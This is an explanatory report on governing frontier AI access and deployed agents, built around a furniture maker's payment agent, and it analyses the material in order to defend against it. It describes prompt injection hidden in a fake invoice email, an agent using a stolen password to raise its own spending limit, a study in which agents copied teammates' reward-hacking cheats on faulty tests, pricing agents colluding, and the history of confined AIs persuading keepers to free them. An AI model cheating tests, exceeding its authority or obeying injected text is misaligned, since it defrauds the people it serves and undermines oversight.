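The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon an open one can do the same things. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by some months, and Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. The lag varies by task, and for some tasks there is none. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, so blocking those tasks in Fable 5 does little to stop a determined attacker. Comparisons with released models can understate the lag, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them.

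Restriction therefore mainly gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on what they can do with it. In cybersecurity, a few months can help a lot. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, and it is working with others to fix them. If an open model can find the same flaws six months later, attackers will not be able to exploit them on machines where they have already been fixed. A few months help less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes longer. Even so, a delay gives governments more time to prepare, and some attackers may give up or get caught in the meantime.

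### Who loses access

The time is largely wasted if the restrictions also keep out the people who would use it to improve defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue closes this gap, but it does so only for defenders who apply before they need it, because those who apply during an attack have to wait for an identity check.

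Anthropic has also relaxed its rules for defenders. Since September, Fable 5.1 has been able to look for software vulnerabilities, though requests for exploits and penetration tests still go to a weaker model. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often than before, but says in the model's system card that they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. OpenAI does not let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, which further limits independent researchers.

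Biologists' access has been restricted more heavily. Silicon Canals reported that, at launch, Fable 5 switched to a weaker model when asked what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut the number of switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models for the time being. The first participants have since joined a programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos.

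Users outside the United States often wait longest for access. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Boston, with the same flaws, but in September only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 to look for them. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that such limits give other countries a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. If they do, American restrictions will cover a smaller share of the world's capable models.

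Safeguards also burden businesses that have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. OpenAI put them even on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* warns that a company using such a model to check chemistry results, for example, may now face refusals, delays or a review of its account.

### Public control of the tiers

Developers design most of these tiers themselves, although Anthropic developed its biology programme in partnership with the US government. Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who may use which models. In the first of their three proposed tiers, anyone could use models anonymously for learning, and developers could publish the weights. In the second, researchers and businesses would register to use more capable models for exploration, with stricter identity checks as the models' abilities increased.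 In the third, only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for approved purposes, with full records and no downloadable weights.

An official would judge each system by its capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these indicated. A developer could not get a powerful agent into the learning tier by selling it to schools, because its capability or autonomy would still put it in a higher tier.

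A public body would have an advantage over a developer because it would not be selling a competing product. A rule against helping people build frontier models, such as Anthropic's covert limit on AI research, might protect the public, but it would also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose carried more weight. A public body could also publish its criteria and hear appeals.

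The proposal has serious drawbacks, though. It would take frontier models away from most of the people who use them now. Fable 5 is on general sale, but under the proposal a freelance programmer might have to join a vetted organisation to keep using it. Officials may also be slow to correct mistakes, whereas Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier within two months of the launch. Toh and Jain accept that thresholds set in law are slow and coarse, which is partly why they prefer independent evaluators.

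International agreement would be harder still. Toh and Jain suggest a standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers communicate. Companies follow those rules voluntarily because their devices may not work with others if they don't. A developer that ignored the access tiers would face no such penalty and might gain customers, so the tiers would need enforcement in every country able to produce a frontier model. A more modest reform within one country would have a public body set the criteria and hear appeals while developers continued to run the checks.

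## What would governing deployed AI agents involve?

Access tiers and safeguard classifiers control who can use a model and which answers it gives. They are much less effective once a customer has connected the model to an email account and a bank account, because a harmful action by an agent, such as paying a fake invoice, often looks like an ordinary one.

An agent may act on its own mistake before anyone notices, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. An agent also usually acts with other people's permissions, such as an employee's login, and deals with websites and other agents that its user does not control.

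### A furniture maker's agent

Suppose a furniture maker with 40 employees uses an agent to order materials and pay invoices. The agent can read and send the firm's email, use a browser and make payments from the firm's bank account. An email arrives that appears to come from the firm's timber supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for $18,400. Fraudsters have sent such emails to human bookkeepers for years. With an agent, they can also use prompt injection, which means hiding text in the message that the model may mistake for an instruction, such as an order to skip the usual checks.

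Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published the most detailed official advice for firms in this position, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It launched the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

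The table lists seven measures that the furniture maker and others could take. "Developer" here covers both the company that trains the model and the one that builds the agent.

| Measure | Who would do it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Deployer | Setup time; the agent cannot finish unexpected tasks | Staff widen them in a hurry and never narrow them again |
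| Spending limits | Deployer and its bank | Large urgent payments have to wait | A fraudster asks for many small payments |
| Human approval | Deployer | Staff time and delay | The approver stops reading |
| Checkable identifier | Developer issues it; websites check it | Both sides must manage digital keys | Dishonest agents don't use one |
| Activity log | Developer, deployer and connected services | Storage, and less privacy for staff | Each company holds only part of the record |
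| Stop procedure | Deployer, with the developer and connected services as backup | Practice drills and interrupted work | Queued tasks carry on |
| Incident report | Deployer and developer | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | Nobody has to report, or nobody recognises the incident |

### Permissions and spending limits

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its task requires. The furniture maker could let its agent read the invoices mailbox but not the director's, visit only approved suppliers' websites, and pay only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit. Even if the agent then tried to follow the fake email's instructions, the payment would fail because the fraudster's account is not on the list.

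IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in software wherever possible instead of writing them into the agent's instructions. A model can stop following an instruction never to add a payee, or a carefully worded email can lead it to make an exception. In either case, the agent still can't add a payee if the payment software gives it no way to do so. IMDA also advises that permissions should expire, and that employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

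Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, whose programmers know in advance which files it will open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. If the timber supplier moves to a new ordering site, the furniture maker's agent will get stuck, and a busy employee may let it visit any site from then on. Many login systems also offer only broad permissions, so permission to answer suppliers' emails may include permission to write to anyone. NIST said in a later post that organisations have struggled with many of these problems for decades.

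A spending limit restricts losses when other measures fail. Suppose the bank caps the agent at $2,000 per payment and $10,000 per day. A fraudster who got onto the approved list could split the $18,400 into ten payments of $1,840. The per-payment cap would allow all ten, but the daily cap would stop the agent after it had sent five, totaling $9,200.

IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use and caps the total it can transfer at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The hardware also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees them and cannot leak them. The cap works well for payroll because the company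 knows roughly what it will pay each month. A furniture maker buying timber at changing prices would need a wider margin, which would leave more room for fraud.

### Approvals and the habit of clicking yes

IMDA recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. The furniture maker might require approval before its agent signs a contract, deletes records or pays a new account. Sending an email is irreversible too, but the agent would save little time if someone had to approve every message.

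One objection to requiring approval is that people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, the employee would spend three hours and 20 minutes approving them. The employee would probably be clicking yes without looking well before a harmful request, such as one to pay a fake invoice, arrived. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users.

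One response is to require approval less often. Dayos, an automation company that IMDA features, scores each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If the furniture maker required approval for only a dozen actions a day, an employee could spend two minutes on each and finish in 24 minutes.

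Firms can also check whether approvers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change what the agent proposes and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent is good. The firm could find out which by occasionally inserting a fake request that the approver ought to reject. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

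The approval request could also be more informative. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language before asking a programmer to approve them, according to IMDA. But if the furniture maker's agent wrote its own explanation, the hidden text in the fraudster's email could influence the explanation too. It would be safer for the payment software to generate a warning, for example by pointing out that the supplier had used a different account for six years. The approver could then phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

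Finally, watching an agent can partly replace approving its actions. In Anthropic's data, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests many were still paying attention. Watching works for a programmer who can undo a change. It would not help the furniture maker, who might not get the money back by interrupting the agent after it had paid the fraudster. These replies are convincing for agents that take a few consequential actions a day, but less so for agents that do thousands of small things quickly. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at that scale.

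### Identifiers and the right to refuse an agent

When the furniture maker's agent visits a supplier's website, the supplier may want to know whether it is dealing with a person or a program, and whose program it is. The agent's developer can give the agent a secret digital key to sign its requests, and publish a matching key that any website can use to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way. A signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the person who sent the agent is honest or whether a fraudster's email has misled the agent.

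Most developers reveal little about how their agents behave. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, collected public information about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own safety report. At least six used code and network addresses designed to make them look like human visitors to websites.

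Developers have a reason to disguise their agents because websites can easily block agents that identify themselves. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for users, accusing Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026).

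On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of hacking laws. In their view, it is the user who accesses the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

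Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. That may be too broad, because the court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary ban, and its reasoning binds only lower federal courts in its region. A website can still try to block agents by technical means or sue someone for breaking its terms of use.

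The case for letting websites refuse agents is that they own the servers and have to deal with mistaken orders, stolen passwords and agents that make too many requests. But shoppers are free to use a browser or screen reader that the shop did not choose, and an agent following their instructions is arguably another such tool. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep a rival's agent out, because it has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising that an agent may ignore. A rule that let websites refuse disguised agents, but limited dominant websites' power to refuse agents that identify themselves, would meet many of these concerns. It would also give honest developers a reason to sign their agents' requests.

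NIST's work does not yet address this problem. Booth and colleagues plan to demonstrate how a company can identify its own agents, link them to the employees they act for and record what they do. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. In October NIST followed their draft with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but it has not produced a finished standard.

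### Logs, stop procedures and incident reports

If the furniture maker did pay the fraudster, it would want to know why. Someone would have to match the developer's records of what the model read and wrote with the firm's records of who approved the payment and the bank's records of where the money went. Wang proposes a single portable record for each action, covering whether the rules allowed it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and how it turned out. A firm could also change developers more easily, because its records would not depend on one company's software. But even a complete log may not reveal the cause. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions.

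To stop the agent, the firm has to cancel queued payments, shut down any other agents that the agent started and withdraw its access to each connected service. Many services give an agent a digital token instead of a password, and some tokens keep working until they expire, even if the firm tries to cancel them. The firm also needs to know which tasks the agent left unfinished. If the agent paid an invoice but did not record the payment, an employee might pay the invoice again. The firm should therefore practise this procedure before it needs it.

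The firm's suppliers and customers have no way to stop the agent. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system that would give affected people this power. Verified individuals would spend credits for or against letting an agent continue. To calculate each side's support, the system would add the square roots of that side's contributions and square the sum. If five supporters spend four credits each, their support is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. A single opponent who spends 36 credits has support of only 6² = 36, even though the five supporters spent just 20 credits in total. If net support fell below a set threshold, the agent would lose its licence to use computing power, and the chips it ran on would enforce the decision.

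This would suit an agent run by a city for its residents better than the furniture maker's agent. The proposal requires a defined group of affected people and reversible harm, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Chandra and colleagues regard manipulation as the main unsolved problem, since the agent might influence the people who vote on it. The hardware is also still a prototype.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI. *Key Practices* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, like those that broke into other companies' systems that summer, but it says deployers may find it useful too. It recommends limiting agents' access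 to networks, building ways to shut them down quickly and running drills. After an incident, it recommends that companies work with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that gets around the operator's rules or safeguards. It would be a control incident if the furniture maker's agent found the finance director's password in an old email and used it to raise its own spending limit. Paying the fraudster because of hidden text in an email would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. The distinction helps researchers who study whether agents exceed their authority on their own, but a firm that collected reports only of control incidents would miss this kind of fraud, which is one of the most likely ways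 for its agent to lose money.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims poorly protected. The agencies ask companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but companies don't have to do so. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would not require a report of an $18,400 fraud either, since they cover only far more serious harm.

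### Who answers for an agent's harm?

An agent cannot pay damages, so a person or company has to. If the furniture maker's agent orders 500 sheets of plywood instead of 50, the firm will probably have to honour the order. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Companies seldom escape liability by blaming the software outside contract law either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

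These rules prevent anyone from blaming the machine, but they do not divide the loss between developer and deployer. The furniture maker could argue that the developer sold an agent that obeyed text hidden in an email. The developer could reply that it had warned customers about prompt injection and that the furniture maker had set no spending limit. Both might be right, and the contract between them will often settle the matter. A developer's standard terms usually limit what it has to pay. The Ninth Circuit's view that it is the user who accesses a website could also shift responsibility towards deployers if other courts adopt it, although the judges were interpreting hacking law, not deciding who pays for accidents.

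The EU AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. Wang notes that the deployer may decide how to organise this oversight, and considers the EU's approach more focused on providers than Singapore's or NIST's.

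The rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and most would not apply to the furniture maker, because the Act's high-risk uses include ranking job applicants but not ordering timber. The Act also requires systems that deal directly with people to be recognisable as AI, so a supplier's employee who exchanged emails with the firm's agent would have to be able to tell that it was AI. The Act does not require an agent to identify itself to a website.

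### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these measures treat the agent as if it worked alone. Companies increasingly use several agents that read one another's work, and this can change how each behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents copy a teammate's cheating. The 17 experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

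Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, usually by making the code return the wrong answer.

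When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of submitted code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A further experiment traced most of this increase to one sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

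Rejecting a cheat made other agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

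Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and no code carried a label. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Honest code could never pass, so the agents were under unusual pressure, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the tasks were programming problems. None of the agents in the networks cheated once they moved to a second problem. An accepted cheat may have shown agents how to pass as well as suggesting that they were allowed to cheat, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

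But the experiments show that testing an agent alone can be very misleading about how it will behave in a team. Luna would have looked fairly reliable to an inspector who saw only the 7%. The choice of model still matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An inspector would learn more by testing each model while it can see examples of other agents' misconduct.

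Suppose the furniture maker adds a second agent to do its bookkeeping, and both agents can see which payments the bank has accepted. If the first agent splits a large order to stay under the spending limit and the payments go through, the second may treat splitting orders as acceptable. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see. For the furniture maker, this could mean searching each day for split payments before payments appear in the shared record.

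Agents from different companies are harder to supervise. IMDA warns that pricing agents could observe one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. The furniture maker could miss this even after testing its own agent thoroughly, because it has no access to its competitors' agents.

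## Why do developers connect their models to more systems?

Many early writers on AI safety assumed that anyone who built a very powerful AI would keep it away from other computers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than people so that researchers could safely study and use their output. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracles", AIs that would only answer questions, and thought they would be safer than AIs that were free to act, though still dangerous.

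Others doubted that confinement would last. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind thinking far faster than its keepers could eventually give them advice that would set it free. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in separate text conversations with two people and persuaded both to let it out. In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the commercial argument that people would want AIs that act, because they are more useful than AIs that only give advice.

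Branwen's prediction was the closest to what happened. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without access to the web. Four months later it announced plugins that let the chatbot browse, run code and use services such as Expedia and Instacart. In April 2023 Tegmark complained in *Time* that the industry had broken all the old rules, including those against teaching a powerful AI to code or connecting it to the internet.

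Developers could fairly reply that the old advice concerned machines far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, which often got arithmetic wrong. But when a developer replaces a model with a better one, the new model can often use the same mailboxes and databases immediately, so access that was safe for a weak model may not be safe for its successor.

### Payment for finished work

Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish when it applied to go public, give some idea of what this kind of work is worth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the amended prospectus of 2 November that quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions.

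Anthropic charges for use by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Suppose someone sends Claude Opus 5.5 a 2,000-token question and gets a 500-token answer. At list prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, Anthropic earns 1.8 cents. If the same person instead asks an agent to check a month of invoices against the firm's bank statements, the agent might call the model 60 times, and each time the model might read 30,000 tokens and write 1,000. Anthropic would then earn $8.40, more than 460 times as much, before any discount for text the model has already read. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes much of the company's growth to customers who deploy more agents to complete more steps.

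Models have also become much better at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that freelancers were paid to complete, and measures how often human judges find the agent's result at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3% at high effort, and that the best of the other models it listed scored about 21%.

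An improvement of this size can make an agent worth buying even though it still fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a firm pays a freelancer $600 for a project. It could try an agent first for $80, including the time to check the result, and hire the freelancer only if the agent failed. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost would be $80 + 0.975 × $600 = $665, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it would be $80 + 0.587 × $600 = $432. The agent starts to save money at a success rate of about 13%.

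This calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs only $80. That is reasonable for the index, because the agents work on files supplied for the project. But a firm's invoices are in its mailbox and accounting software, and an agent that fails there could delete a record or pay the wrong person.

Developers have designed their products to reach those systems. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the original October prospectus on Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other applications. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat app so that users can go from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. Business users who do not write code still spend less than $75 a month on average, while about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supply 74% of revenue.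 If Anthropic wants office workers to spend as much as programmers do, its agents will need access to the software those workers use.

None of these figures isolates the effect of connection, because the models improved at the same time. Better models alone would probably have produced some of the growth.

### The cost of leaving

A chatbot is easy to replace, because a customer can paste the same question into a rival's app. Replacing an agent takes longer, because the furniture maker would have to set its permissions again, rewrite its instructions, test the approval process and retrain the staff who use it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the prospectus, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within about a year but that switching costs do not. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which customers have built into their systems for testing and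 releasing software.

The accounts only partly support this. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. But customers may have stayed because they liked the product. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Most customers could probably move their future spending to another company without breaking a contract.

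Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Large buyers also have bargaining power, since Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue between January and September (McEachran, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 2026). Lock-in is probably stronger for small firms that cannot afford to maintain two sets of agents.

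### Information from use

A connected agent can also give its developer better information about mistakes. A chatbot's developer seldom learns whether an answer was right. But if a coding agent runs the customer's tests, the results show whether the code worked, and a change that the user undoes probably had something wrong with it.

In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described how it retrained its code-suggestion model on programmers' decisions to accept or ignore earlier suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

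Frontier developers have less freedom to use their largest customers' data this way. Business contracts usually rule out training on the customer's data by default, as does Anthropic's promise about its 30-day records. A developer can still track which tool calls fail without training on anyone's documents. Information is therefore still a reason to connect models to more systems, but probably a weaker one than the prospect of more sales.

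### A shared protocol

Developers also connect their models to more systems because rivals do. If ChatGPT can update a customer's sales records and Claude cannot, the customer may move that work to ChatGPT. A shared technical standard has made it much cheaper for every developer to match rivals' connections.

A common standard reduces the work of connecting models to tools such as calendars, databases and payment services. Connecting five models to 200 tools takes 1,000 links (5 × 200) if programmers write a separate one for each pair, but only 205 adapters (5 + 200) if every model and tool uses the same standard. A sixth model would then need one more adapter instead of 200 more links. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* gives this reduction as the purpose of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open-source software in November 2024.

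Under MCP, the owner of a tool runs a program called a server. The server sends the AI app a list of available actions, such as searching messages or creating an invoice, and the details each one needs. The model chooses an action and fills in the details, the app passes the request to the server, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The model can then choose another action, so a single user's request can lead to many. To prepare someone for a meeting, for example, ChatGPT might check a calendar, find recent Slack messages and emails, and read documents in Google Drive.

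MCP saves work only if Anthropic's rivals also use it, which helps explain why Anthropic gave the protocol away. If only Claude used it, 200 tools would need 201 adapters instead of 200 links. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and by December ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). That month Anthropic announced, in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, that it was handing the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic gave up some lock-in, because a server built for Claude also works with ChatGPT. In return, Claude can use tools that their owners connected mainly to reach ChatGPT's much larger audience.

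At the handover, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its programming kits. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the download count greatly overstates the number of users. Use has grown quickly since. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January, and that calls more than doubled in August alone. The foundation promotes the protocol and does not give the number of calls. The January level may have been low, because OpenAI was still expanding its connected tools. Resend, an email-sending service, passed one million MCP calls a month at about the same time.

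The protocol's maintainers have adapted it for this traffic. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July 2026 version as the largest update since the launch. Each request now carries all the information needed to process it, so any available machine can handle it and a company can add machines as demand grows. The update also strengthened authentication, the checks on who is making a request.

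Public counts omit many of the most sensitive connections. The Agentic AI Foundation says companies link MCP to customer databases, internal wikis and project trackers behind their own firewalls every day. Outsiders therefore have little idea how much access agents have.

MCP makes it much faster to connect a model to a system, which removes an accidental safeguard. When a connection took a programmer two weeks, someone had to decide that it was worth the trouble. An employee who can add one in a minute might do so without asking anybody. MCP does not itself give an agent permission to do anything, so the owner of each system still has to grant access.

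### Computing bills

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra's breakdown, about $447.5 billion of this falls before 2031, or about $105 billion a year, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half to cover the commitments before 2031, not counting salaries and other costs.

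Such commitments encourage a company to find more work for its models. It has to pay for much of the capacity whether or not customers use it, so once a data centre is running, almost any extra paid task helps cover the cost. Agents are a good source of such work because they use so much computing. Falling prices add to the pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and the company has to sell more tokens to make up the difference.

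Anthropic can pay its bills for now without connecting its models more widely. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It has also recently been short of computing capacity, and expensive short-term capacity was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. While capacity is short, an agent working through one customer's files uses computing that Anthropic could have sold to someone else. The incentive to fill data centres will strengthen if new ones open faster than demand grows.

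Developers also lose revenue when they turn away customers. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion.

### A model of one developer's choice

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these incentives can lead a developer to connect its model to too many systems, and why making the developer pay for all the harm may not produce the best result either.

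Let k be how widely the developer connects its model, from 0 for a chatbot with no tools to 1 for an agent with access to everything its customers use. The developer earns 100k − 50k², in millions of dollars. Each connection earns less than the one before because customers connect the most useful tools first. Expected harm is 60k², which grows faster as k rises because an agent that can both read email and move money can do damage that neither ability allows alone. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly describes a risk that grows as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems.

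The developer bears a share s of the harm, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Its payoff is therefore 100k − 50k² − 60sk². This is highest where a little more connection would add nothing, so 100 − 100k − 120sk = 0, or k = 100/(100 + 120s). A developer that bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1) chooses k = 0.89, and one that bears all of it (s = 1) chooses k = 0.45.

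Users may also gain more than they pay. Suppose they receive an extra benefit of 50k that the developer cannot charge for, such as time saved. The total for everyone is then 150k − 110k², which is highest at k = 0.68. The table compares the three levels, with amounts rounded and in millions of dollars.

| Connection | Developer's earnings before harm | Users' extra benefit | Expected harm | Total for everyone |
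|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (developer bears 10% of harm) | 49.4 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.68 (best for everyone) | 44.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 51.1 |
| 0.45 (developer bears all harm) | 35.1 | 22.7 | 12.4 | 45.5 |

The developer's choice of k differs from the best one because the developer doesn't count users' extra benefit or any harm that falls on others. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 adds $4.5 million to the developer's earnings, $5 million to users' extra benefit and $6.6 million to expected harm. The increase is worthwhile overall, since the gains total $9.5 million. A developer that bears all the harm refuses it, because it would pay $6.6 million to earn $4.5 million. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm accepts it, but also accepts further increases that cost other people more than the developer and users gain together.

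With these numbers, full responsibility for harm leaves people slightly worse off in total than 10% responsibility. This depends heavily on users' extra benefit. If the benefit were zero, the best level for everyone would be 0.45, which is what a developer with full responsibility would choose. If it were 10k, the best level would be 0.5, and full responsibility would still come close.

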